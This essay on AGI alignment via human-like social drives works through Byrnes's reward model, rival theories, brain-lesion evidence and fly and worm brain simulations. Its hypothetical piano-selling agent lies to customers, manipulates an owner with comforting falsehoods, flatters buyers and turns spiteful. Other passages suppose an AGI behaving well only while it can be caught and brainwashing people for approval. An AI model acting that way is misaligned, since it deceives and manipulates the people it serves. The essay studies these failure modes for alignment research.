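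What happens next depends on whether you regard the person as a friend or an enemy. A simplified version of his account fits on one line. Let *v* be how good you believe the other person feels, from −1 to 1. Let *s* be 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and let *w* be how strongly you react to that person. Your reward is then

*r* = *w* × *s* × *v*.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) uses the term Sympathy Reward for the positive reward you get when a friend is happy and the negative reward you get when a friend suffers. With an enemy the sign flips, so their suffering is pleasant, which he calls Schadenfreude Reward. When the other person's feeling is about you, he calls these two reactions Approval Reward, which makes you want your friends to think well of you, and Provocation Reward, which makes you want to pick fights with your enemies. He describes this scheme as oversimplified and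 suspects that different groups of hypothalamic cells handle friends and enemies.

Readers of his posts have found cases that fit it badly. One reader of *Social drives 1* cited Tesser and colleagues (1988), who found that being outdone at something we care about is more threatening when the other person is close to us. The reader also pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing that soldier's side. If so, *s* would have to change with the subject and the moment rather than stay fixed for each person, which would make the circuit harder to identify in a brain or write into a program.

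Another objection, in the comments on *Social drives 2*, is that approval can explain why people keep punishing those who break a norm, but not how the punishment started. Sympathy for victims might have started it where the behaviour was harmful, but people also punish harmless offences against fashion. Byrnes welcomed the objection and suggested that social patterns first arise from non-social causes, and social motives then build on them.

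Approval Reward matters to Byrnes mainly because he thinks it develops into pride. Someone who enjoys the approval of friends also enjoys imagining it when they're absent, and gradually comes to take pride in being the sort of person they would admire. People can even care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them. This motive gives them no reason to manipulate the judge, since nobody can flatter a cartoon character. It can also lead people to keep to a principle even when everyone around them will think less of them for it.

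### The same agent with sympathy added

Suppose the programmers solve the grounding problem and give the piano agent Sympathy Reward, but no reward from approval and no reaction to enemies. A cracked piano comes in, with an even chance that the crack will ruin it within a few years, whether or not the buyer ever blames the dealer. The thought of a disappointed buyer now gives the agent negative reward, whereas the original agent had no reason to care whether the piano was ruined.

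If the agent weighs the buyer's disappointment as heavily as a £1,000 loss, the lie is still worth £750, against £300 for honesty. Honesty would be worth more only if the weight were above £1,900. With a smaller weight, the agent would have some real concern for its customers but still lie to them, though it might steer the worst pianos towards people who would mind less.

Sympathy is also about how people feel, and the truth often makes them feel worse, so honesty would need a separate source. When the piano starts to buzz, for example, the agent could falsely tell its owner that the weather is damp and the noise will pass. She would be happier for a while, so the agent would get more reward. The agent would be manipulating her out of kindness, as the receptionist who told comforting lies might have done.

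The agent could also avoid feeling bad about disappointed customers by not thinking about them. Byrnes says that people are constantly and implicitly deciding whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly based on which feels better. An agent with the same drive might take a warm interest in buyers until their orders went out for delivery and then lose interest in them.

The detectors could lead the agent to favour customers who visit the showroom, whose faces and voices it can perceive, over those abroad who send only text. It might give a discount to a regular who brings a charming toddler, and recover the money from people it knows only by email. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes treats this as a general problem of getting the right moral circle. An AGI might be as indifferent to humans as most people are to bacteria, or it might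 spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

If the programmers also copied the friend-or-enemy switch, the agent could become spiteful. It might reclassify a customer who haggles rudely and then leaves a bad review as an enemy, and would then find it rewarding in itself to sell him a dreadful piano, perhaps even at a loss. The version that wanted only knowledge and profit would never have taken a loss to hurt a customer, so adding a human drive can make a machine cruel in a way that greed alone wouldn't.

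Byrnes would set the switch permanently to "friend". He argues that an agent without spite could still stand up to bullies, because it would have sympathy for their victims and could reason about how to help. But he isn't sure that spite can be removed without side effects. If an agent recognises other people's emotions by briefly simulating them, leaving out a major emotion could interfere with its sympathy. He has considered keeping spite at a very low level, or only during training.

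Approval Reward would lead to flattery, because telling customers that they play beautifully is an easy way to win their good opinion. Byrnes thinks that an AGI seeking people's short-term approval would flatter them, and that one seeking their eventual approval would have a reason to brainwash them.

Very strong sympathy can also be dangerous. Byrnes writes that a powerful machine that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, regardless of their plans for their lives. He looks to Approval Reward to prevent this, because in humans it supports respect for other people's preferences, although the same drive makes the piano agent a flatterer.

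### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes sees two broad ways to build a brain-like AGI with good motives. Builders of a "controlled" AGI would choose a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without disastrous side effects, and try to give it to the machine directly. Builders of a "social-instinct" AGI would work out which innate drives produce human moral feelings, then install an edited version of those drives in the machine. They might not know exactly what motives it would end up with, so their confidence in it would have to come from understanding the process that formed them. The approaches can be combined, and in his series Byrnes recommended working on both.

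Byrnes was more hopeful about copying human social instincts, because decent people exist and nobody has seen a controlled general intelligence. The existence of decent people is some evidence that the approach can work, but it would be much stronger if the machine resembled humans in every respect, which it almost certainly won't. The machine probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, it might have ten times as many neurons as a human, and its builders will probably have copied the relevant circuits imperfectly. They would therefore need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, which Byrnes compares to a textbook that nobody has written yet.

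Installing or editing the drives without such a theory would be risky. Byrnes raises the possibility that a sense of fairness develops from the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case removing jealousy could leave a machine that didn't care about fairness.

Good parenting wouldn't replace the drives. Wolves and chimpanzees raised lovingly at home have sometimes badly injured the people who raised them, because the animals lack the innate reactions that make a human child respond to such an upbringing in a human way.

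In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines that somebody has already built a powerful brain-like AGI that lies and cheats for reward, that other groups are close behind, and that the programmers ask him what to put in the reward function. He suggests three ingredients. First, the machine needs identifiable concepts for human emotions, and he leans towards having researchers look for these inside a trained system and label them. Second, it needs a push to pay attention to people. Third, it needs situations that trigger the social rewards. Watching videos of people might be enough to trigger the sympathy reward, but the approval reward requires people who talk to the machine and react to what it does.

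Even if all this worked, the machine might behave decently only while it could be caught. Byrnes spends much of the notes arguing with himself about this. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A machine far more intelligent than everyone around it might never have a reason to picture that. But he notices that he worries about being caught even in lies the other person wouldn't mind, and that annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident he's right. He concludes that pride in being honest matters most to him. He thinks motives like this can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

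His introspection makes this plausible for one person, and he admits his experience may not be typical. Such introspection is weak evidence about whether a machine would keep this kind of motive after becoming vastly more powerful than any human has been.

The notes describe two ways pride could form. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires value wine, or because he loved wine first and came to admire others who shared his enthusiasm. Byrnes prefers the second pattern for an AGI. If the machine learned from the approval of people it admired, it would probably learn to *seem* honest, which he thinks is easier than learning to be honest. If it hated confusion and enjoyed understanding things, it might take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. His favourite plan is to build such a machine, with the temperament of a disagreeable nerd, and have it advise humans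 about the dangers of advanced AI. He expects it to fail, but he likes the alternatives less.

Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows what reward function would reliably stop a brain-like AGI from being callously indifferent to people, and that nobody has a full working model of human emotions, which would help with labelling them. He also does not know how strong sympathy should be. He reasons that extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so there should be a range in between where it influences behaviour without overriding other motives. That seems reasonable, but a machine within that range could still behave badly, as the piano agent does when its sympathy is too weak to make it honest.

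He also describes two problems with a machine that keeps learning. Suppose people give it labelled examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and it develops gut reactions from them. If people keep updating those reactions, the machine will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what people meant. If people stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did.

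The other dilemma is whether to lock in a machine's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If people do, the machine might be brittle and couldn't grow morally. If they don't, they can't be confident about what it will want after its ideas have changed radically. Byrnes leans towards letting the values keep updating, which is roughly how human societies already work, and hopes that a machine with good values would use foresight to protect them.

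One reader of the notes proposed making AI systems very averse to risk, as an alternative to giving them human social drives. Such a system might prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied that the offer would work only while people controlled what the system could get, because once it could act freely, it could take what it wanted with little risk. The reader agreed that this was a real flaw but still thought the proposal workable.

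### Rival accounts of where the motives come from

Byrnes's expectation of alien motives depends on social drives being optional. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly (2017) defend using human psychology to predict how an AGI would behave if it imitated the essential computations of human cognition. However, they propose that basic drives promoting social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities, as well as a means of making the machine friendly. If so, some social drives would move into the first category in Byrnes's scheme, and developers would have to include them to get a working AGI.

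Byrnes's examples of capable people with unusual social instincts don't rule this out. He acknowledges that the highly capable sociopaths he has known had some social instincts, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys. He also thinks a push to attend to people might be necessary. The disagreement may therefore be about how much social motivation is needed for intelligence. If brain-inspired systems rewarded only for curiosity and profit repeatedly failed to learn language or long-term planning, but succeeded once given a drive to interact with people, that would favour Jilk and his colleagues. If the piano agent became competent without such a drive, that would favour Byrnes.

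Even a clear result in favor of Jilk and his colleagues wouldn't show that intelligence requires kindness, because a drive to interact with people could still produce a charming manipulator. They also suggest giving an AGI human social instincts and then raising it in something like a loving family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but may not be practical. If the machine could live through 20 years of experience in a week, waiting for humans to reply would take up most of its training time. One of the four researchers has since written that he no longer considers their approach adequate, because human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and humans often behave badly outside their usual social setting.

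*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) similarly proposes basing an AI's goals on the emotional systems that mammals share, then adding specifically human elaborations and the products of human culture. An AI that started with this model of human motives might need fewer examples to learn what people value. But the shared systems listed in the paper include rage as well as care, so the AI's builders would have to decide what to edit, as Byrnes would. An AI could also learn what people value without adopting those values. The piano agent, for example, would find such knowledge useful for sales.

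*Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on animal and human intelligence, the only general intelligence that exists. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain and machine learning, goes further than most in this direction, regarding the brain as a general-purpose learning machine and expecting AGI to be similar to it. He has proposed improving on the brain's mechanisms for empathy and testing the results in simulated worlds. A commenter on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* defends the comparison with humans on the grounds that an AGI would be an artificial system that thinks, which puts it in a class with humans and almost nothing else. The commenter adds that people who expected AI to be human-like did better at predicting the success of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks.

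The success of deep learning is a reason to expect human-like learning, but Byrnes expects that too and still predicts alien motives, so it doesn't decide between his view and Cannell's. A better test would be to give several brain-inspired systems the same human education but different reward functions. If they all came to care about people in recognisably human ways, Cannell's view would gain support. Byrnes would expect their motives to differ with their rewards.

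Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope put forward in 2022, assumes, much as Byrnes does, that the cortex begins largely blank and that innate circuits provide rewards. But they emphasise that a learner doesn't necessarily come to want reward itself. Each reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, and over time these form "shards", learned values that become active in situations like those that produced them. A child who gets reward from drinking juice, for example, learns to seek juice when some seems to be nearby.

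On this view, the piano agent might never want profit for its own sake. If every piano in its first year were sound, honest descriptions would keep leading to sales, and the agent might come to value matching families with good instruments. It could then avoid lying about the first cracked soundboard because lying would conflict with that value. The order of its experiences would therefore matter a great deal. In his revised series, however, Byrnes advises builders to mostly ignore an AGI's childhood environment. Because an AGI never stops learning, he expects it to settle into whatever suits its innate drives and the real world, much as grown children drop habits their parents taught them.

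Researchers could test this with two copies of the agent that have the same reward function. One would spend its first year selling only sound pianos, while the other would handle cracked ones from the beginning. Both would then get the same mixed stock and be free to experiment. The result would favour shard theory if the first agent were still more honest after several years, and Byrnes's view if both ended up telling the same profitable lies. A brief difference would be weak evidence for either view, because any learner takes time to change its habits.

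The remaining competing argument concerns why our ancestors became intelligent. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates evolved much of their intelligence to deal with one another, an idea later writers called the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. On this view, managing allies and outwitting rivals helped primates survive and reproduce, so evolution favoured brains that were good at both. Someone who accepts this might expect any intelligence modelled on ours to be manipulative.

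The hypothesis that the cortex grew large because of social competition doesn't establish that much. Such a cortex might still be a general learner, just as hands that evolved for climbing can play the piano. A machine modelled on it could also have the ability to manipulate people without any wish to. But if evolution adapted the cortex's learning rules to social problems, a brain-inspired agent might learn to manipulate people unusually easily, and the piano agent would tell its first deliberate lie sooner.

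Biologists compare primate species to test whether large brains evolved for social manoeuvring or for finding food. If brain size increases with group size, that favours the social explanation, whereas a closer link with diet favours the food explanation, and published comparisons have supported each. For machines, a more useful experiment would give a brain-inspired system with no experience of people two equally difficult prediction problems, one about agents with hidden beliefs and one about machinery with hidden parts. If the system consistently learned about the agents faster, its learning rules would probably have a social bias. Equal speed would suggest a general learner, whose skill with people would depend on how much time it spent with them and what it gained from them.

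## Evidence from altered human brains

Byrnes expects engineers to leave out the drives behind sympathy, partly because some very capable people seem to lack them. Such people also matter for whole-brain emulation, because if a brain fault can destroy kindness but not intelligence, an inaccurate copy could do its job well without whatever made the original person considerate. If faults always destroyed both, the copy would be useless and nobody would put it to work.

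Bostrom worries that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to be economically useful, according to *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the study guide to his book. Eth is less worried because he thinks the brain is resilient to small perturbations, so an emulation could tolerate minor mistakes, but he cites no study for this. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the nearest evidence comes from people with brain injuries, patients taking drugs that act on the brain, and unusually callous children.

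### Damage in adulthood

Much of this research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six people with damage there on both sides of the brain, four from burst aneurysms and two from tumour surgery. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, though three had abnormal scores on tests of memory or mental control. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt, using interviews and reports from relatives. Five had severe impairments in all three, and the sixth had milder ones.

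The six patients then answered questions about 50 imaginary situations, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Some were dilemmas about harming one person directly to help several others, such as smothering a baby to save a group. On the 13 hardest of these, the patients' odds of approving the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other damage. But all six patients, like nearly everyone else, refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the moral rules and relied on them because they no longer had the usual emotional reaction to hurting someone.

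The relatives' reports are more direct evidence about kindness than the dilemmas are, because killing one person to save five isn't obviously unkind. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts them with a game played for real money. In that game, patients with the same kind of damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people, even though this cost them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poorly controlled anger. A copy with a similar fault might therefore become furious about a small slight even if a stranger's death didn't move it.

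The result on dilemmas has held up fairly well. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies with the same pattern, some in patients with frontal head injuries or a dementia that damages the frontal lobes. Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, were less willing than healthy people to sacrifice one person for others.

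The best evidence on kindness itself comes from *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024). Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues measured what people did instead of asking what they would do. They tested 25 people with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. The groups did not differ in cognitive ability or apathy. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle, at 30 to 70 per cent of their maximum strength, for two to ten credits. The credits turned into real money, which went to an anonymous stranger on half the trials.

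The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as everyone else did. For the stranger, they earned 27 per cent less than the healthy participants and 24 per cent less than the patients with other damage. They also squeezed less hard when the stranger would benefit. They were less willing to help but not correspondingly less willing to work for themselves, which is close to what Bostrom fears in a low-fidelity emulation. But the loss was only partial, and the damage affected more than generosity, since these patients also turned down more of the easiest offers than healthy people did.

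Patients with damage near the midline gave the stranger less help, while those with damage further to the side gave more than patients with injuries elsewhere. Errors in copying a brain could therefore make the emulation kinder than the original person.

### Damage in infancy

Two people who suffered prefrontal damage as babies had much worse problems. A vehicle ran over one of them when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, and nobody noticed anything unusual until she was three, when punishment had little effect on her. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied constantly and had no friends. She later had a baby and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. Surgeons removed a tumour from the other patient's brain when he was three months old. He grew up to steal, threaten people and lie, often for no apparent reason, and neither patient showed any guilt.

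Both scored normally on tests of general intellectual ability. They also had stable homes, attentive parents and well-adjusted siblings, so bad upbringing is an unlikely explanation.

Still, the two patients lacked more than kindness. Both did badly on tests of planning, and in a gambling game they kept choosing large immediate rewards that led to larger losses. Neither could hold a job. An emulation with the same faults would be a poor worker, so its makers would probably notice them quickly. The patients also weren't skilled manipulators, since their misdeeds and attempts to cover them up were almost childishly transparent.

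Adults with similar damage can usually still explain what is right and wrong, and they seldom steal or attack people. These two patients reasoned about moral problems mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, as a child might. They may never have learned what the adults learned before being injured. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, also found that people whose ventromedial damage dated from childhood made more self-interested moral judgements. One participant thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

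Two patients could easily be exceptional. Researchers also examined seven people who had suffered prefrontal damage before birth or in early childhood. Five had social problems but largely normal intellect, one had both social and wider cognitive problems, and one had no significant impairment of either kind.

These cases complicate Eth's claim about resilience. Children often recover from brain injuries better than adults do, but *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* notes that the opposite seems to be true of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, possibly because distant parts of the brain need this region to develop normally. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review of brain injury, cites two studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning,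 so the young brain may protect intelligence better than it protects decency.

An emulation of an adult would start with decades of moral learning, so it should resemble the adult patients more. But it would have to keep learning, and current brain simulations mostly lack the rules by which connections between neurons change. A fault in those rules might not affect the emulation's behaviour until long after its makers had declared it a success.

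### Crime and aggression after brain damage

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, collected 17 published cases of previously normal people who committed crimes after brain damage. No single region was damaged in every case. The researchers then used data on normal brain connectivity to find the regions functionally connected to each damaged area, meaning those whose activity tends to rise and fall with it. All 17 damaged areas were connected to the same network. A second set of 23 cases, in which it was less certain that the damage came before the crimes, gave the same result.

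The network includes regions involved in moral judgement, weighing rewards and working out what other people think, but not those involved in empathy or cognitive control. These cases therefore only weakly support the idea that people turn to crime because they have lost sympathy for others.

Other scientists had doubts about the method. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*, the neuropsychologist Huw Williams wondered about people who had the same damage and never offended. Graeme Fairchild pointed out that criminals are more likely to injure their brains, for example by fighting or driving while drunk. Seena Fazel added that doctors tend to write up a case only when they see a link between the damage and the crime. His team had reviewed 35 studies of violence with 1,288 participants, and the most common finding was no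 difference in the volume of grey matter, which contains most of the brain's cell bodies.

Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, took a similar approach to 61 people who had become aggressive or irritable, or had committed violent crimes, after brain damage. They compared these cases with 716 in which damage had caused other symptoms, and found two networks instead of one. The larger group had 47 patients with damage connected to the ventromedial region, 25 of whom had committed crimes. But 29 of the 61 patients had also been in the study by Darby and colleagues, so this isn't an independent replication. And because most of the aggression was impulsive, the study is weak evidence about calculated manipulation.

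The connections between brain regions may matter as much as the regions themselves. Dolan (2025) reports on research in which damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking the frontal and temporal lobes, was more common in people who became criminals after a brain injury. An emulation could reproduce both lobes well and still go wrong if its makers mapped the fibres between them badly.

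### Drugs, genes and psychopathy

A drug can change what people want while leaving their brain's wiring largely unchanged. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in movement and in learning from reward. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, buying, sex or binge eating in 17.1 per cent of those taking an agonist, compared with 6.9 per cent of the rest.

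The researchers observed the patients at one point in time and didn't assign the drugs at random, so some of the difference could have other causes. About 83 per cent of patients on agonists had none of these problems. Compulsive gambling also isn't the same as unkindness, although a gambler who hides debts from his wife may become deceitful without caring about her any less. In an emulation, engineers could map every connection correctly but set one chemical signal slightly too high and produce a person with different appetites.

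Genes also influence how callous a person is. Essi Viding and colleagues published a study in 2005 based on teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins. Such studies rely on the fact that identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and *r*ᶠ the correlation between fraternal twins, a rough estimate of the share of variation due to genes is

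*h*² = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ᶠ).

Viding's team used a version of this method designed for extreme scores, which measures how far the twin of a very callous child falls back towards the average. They attributed about 67 per cent of the difference between very callous children and the rest to genes, and found no sign that growing up in the same home made twins more similarly callous. For antisocial behaviour, the genetic share was 81 per cent in children who were callous and 30 per cent in those who weren't.

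This fits Byrnes's view that sympathy depends on innate drives but doesn't establish it. Genes could instead make a child fearless, and a fearless child might learn less from being told off. The ratings also came from teachers, who may judge identical twins to be more alike than they are. The study does suggest that callousness can arise without an injury. If the physical difference between a callous child and a warm one is subtle, an emulation would have to reproduce details much finer than the large lesions in the patient studies.

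Psychopathy is the most worrying example because it combines the loss of kindness with manipulation. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes it as a developmental disorder marked by callous, manipulative, egocentric and impulsive behaviour, and suggests that poor ventromedial function and a lack of empathy may be central to it. People with psychopathy can understand what others want well enough to exploit them, but their impulsiveness can ruin their careers. Psychopathy is therefore better evidence that people can manipulate others without sympathy than that they can lose sympathy and keep everything else.

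### How exact a copy would have to be

Bostrom's argument depends on a fault that reduces kindness but leaves enough judgement for useful work. Lockwood and colleagues' patients come closest to having such a fault. The two people injured as babies are evidence against the argument, because the damage that made them unkind also made them unemployable. If most faults worked like theirs, engineers who wanted a productive emulation would also have to repair much of its character. Nobody knows which kind of fault would be more common.

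Eth can point to the adult patients who kept their knowledge of right and wrong, and to the fact that only a small fraction of people with damage in any given place turn to crime. But losing a whole patch of cortex is a large change, while copying errors would probably be small and spread through the whole brain. The lesion studies therefore show which large losses matter without testing how many small errors a brain can tolerate.

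The effect of copying errors would depend largely on whether they cancelled out. Suppose a circuit adds up signals from a million equally strong connections, and each connection's strength is copied with an error of about 10 per cent. If the errors are random and independent, the total will typically be off by 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 per cent, which hardly matters. If the scanner makes every connection 10 per cent too strong, the total will be off by the full 10 per cent. Eth's claim is therefore plausible for random errors. Systematic errors are more like a drug that acts on the same chemical signal throughout the brain, and the Parkinson's patients are a reason to worry about such errors even when the wiring is copied correctly.

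Eth also expects psychology and psychiatry to help people recognise an antisocial emulation. They probably would, but an interview alone could miss a great deal. Koenigs's patients knew the rules and gave ordinary answers to the easier dilemmas, and much of the evidence that they had changed came from their families. Comparing the emulation's choices with those of the person it came from would reveal more, especially if helping a stranger meant giving up something real, such as free time. Testers would have to keep comparing them for a long time, since the girl with the head injury seemed well for almost two years.

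## What brain simulations have reproduced so far

Nobody has copied a person, so researchers cannot compare a human copy with the original. They do have working models of a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's brain, which they can compare with the well-studied behavior of real worms and flies. Some of the simulated flies walk, groom and find food, but it is hard to tell how much of this behavior comes from the copied wiring.

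### From dead tissue to a running model

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom divided whole-brain emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scans into a software model, and simulating that model along with a body and its surroundings. Most of this was theory at the time. Laboratories now preserve, slice and image small brains much as Bostrom outlined, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Electron microscopes can show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. Software then traces the connections and people proofread them, which produces a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections.

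A connectome doesn't specify how each neuron behaves. The images used to map it contain little information about the molecules that make a synapse strong or a cell quick to fire, so modellers have to infer these properties from recordings of living brains, borrow them from other studies, or guess. The most complete recordings so far cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain or half of a worm's neurons at once, and recordings usually last minutes or hours. According to the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Press & Media* page, the shortage of such data is the main bottleneck, more than hardware or algorithms.

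The last step is to connect the model to a simulated body. A brain model on its own can respond only to the input researchers supply, whereas an animal's movements change what it senses next.

### A worm, and a fly's brain without a body

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, which models 136 of them, including their branching shapes, and connects them to a simulated body in a three-dimensional world. The simulated worm zigzagged towards an attractant much as real worms do. But the team had adjusted the model to match recordings of neural activity in live worms, so the movement didn't come from the wiring map alone. BAAIWorm also includes only 45 per cent of the worm's neurons, too few to count as a "whole brain" by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, which requires at least 90 per cent.

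Philip Shiu and colleagues fitted almost nothing in their fly model, which they described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). It has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and every neuron has identical properties. A neuron's voltage *v* drifts back towards its resting value *v*₀ while input *g* from other neurons pushes it up or down:

*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*.

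When a neuron's voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires and resets. Each neuron it connects to then receives an input of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, positive or negative depending on which chemical the sending neuron releases. The input fades within a few thousandths of a second. With the model's time constants, one spike arriving through about 160 excitatory synapses is enough to make a resting neuron fire, while a spike through a weaker connection must combine with other inputs.

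When Shiu's team activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Activating touch-sensing neurons identified the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. The team also predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its proboscis, or mouthpart, and tested these predictions in live flies. The only number the team fitted was the 0.275 millivolts. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) says this value was chosen so that sugar would fire the proboscis's motor neuron, so that response was partly built in.

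Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* credits this model with predicting "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". But the model had no body, so it produced no movements to score. Shiu's team tested predictions about which neurons respond and what happens when a particular neuron is active. The figure can therefore be at most a success rate for predictions like these, mainly about feeding and grooming, and not the share of a fly's behaviour that the model reproduces.

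### Eon's fly and the ones that followed

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean off dust, and then eats. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

The later technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon combined Shiu's brain model with published models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software sent sensory signals to the brain model and read the activity of a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Flies have about 1,300 of these neurons, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*.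 The commands went to controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies, rather than to a simulated nerve cord, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should turn the body or speed it up. The visual signals reached the brain model but barely affected what the fly did, and Eon calls them "decorative".

When the simulated fly stops to clean itself, the copied wiring carries the signal from the dusty antenna to a grooming command, and a trained controller moves the legs. Eon adds that internal states, hormones and learning are largely missing. A real fly that has just eaten may ignore sugar it would have rushed to an hour earlier. The simulated fly has nothing corresponding to hunger, so it can reproduce feeding behaviour without the motive for it.

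The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had published code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the link between brain and body. That link was the new part, and outsiders couldn't check it without the code. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that without those details it is unclear whether Eon's fly is any more accurate than a random network attached to the same body. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the criticism and said the fly was "not a full blown copy".

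Later in 2026, the release of a male fly's connectome, including its nerve cord, led amateurs to post many videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber, controlling robots and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw, and its creator said it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. In other demonstrations, the controller trained on top of the connectome was so flexible that the connectome hardly mattered.

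### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and their colleagues posted an experiment, published in *eLife* in August 2026, showing that a simulated fly's walking proves little about the brain simulation controlling it. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and called the result a digital sphinx, after the mythical creature with parts from different animals. The fly's body sent sensory information to the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the body moved like a real fly, and the sphinx learned to walk like one. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs.

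Let *x* be the state of the fly's body, *B*(*x*) the activity that this state produces in the brain model, and *D* the decoder. A real fly in state *x* would move its muscles according to some pattern *M*(*x*). Training adjusts *D* until

*D*(*B*(*x*)) ≈ *M*(*x*).

If different body states *x* always produce different activity in *B*, a flexible enough decoder can work out *x* from that activity and produce the right movement. The brain model only has to pass the information through without losing it. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told The Transmitter that even a network of about 300 neurons contains enough for deep learning to do this.

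The same could happen with kindness. Suppose a company scanned a woman's brain, ran a model of it, and trained a decoder on her letters to turn the model's activity into speech. The result might sound as kind as she was even if a model of a worm's brain replaced the model of hers. Her family would be talking mostly to the decoder, which is much like the diary-trained language model that Zanichelli and colleagues contrast with a real emulation.

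The sphinx shows that lifelike movement can't be evidence of a faithful copy when somebody has trained the system to produce that movement. It doesn't show that Eon's fly was equally arbitrary. Eon used neurons with known roles in steering and grooming, and Shiu's brain model had separately passed tests without a body.

### Scrambled brains and hand-written rules

One way to avoid the problem is to leave out the trained decoder and check whether the same setup fails when the wiring is wrong. Minnick and colleagues did this with a simulation of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They used Shiu's settings, trained nothing, and connected the 172,433 simulated neurons to a body through fixed rules. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When the researchers changed which neurons were connected to each other, but kept the number and signs of each neuron's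 connections, it reached 18 per cent.

It would be natural to conclude that the fly's wiring contains a circuit for steering towards food. But one of the rules that the researchers wrote does the steering. In simplified form it is

turn to the left = *V* × (*L* − *R*),

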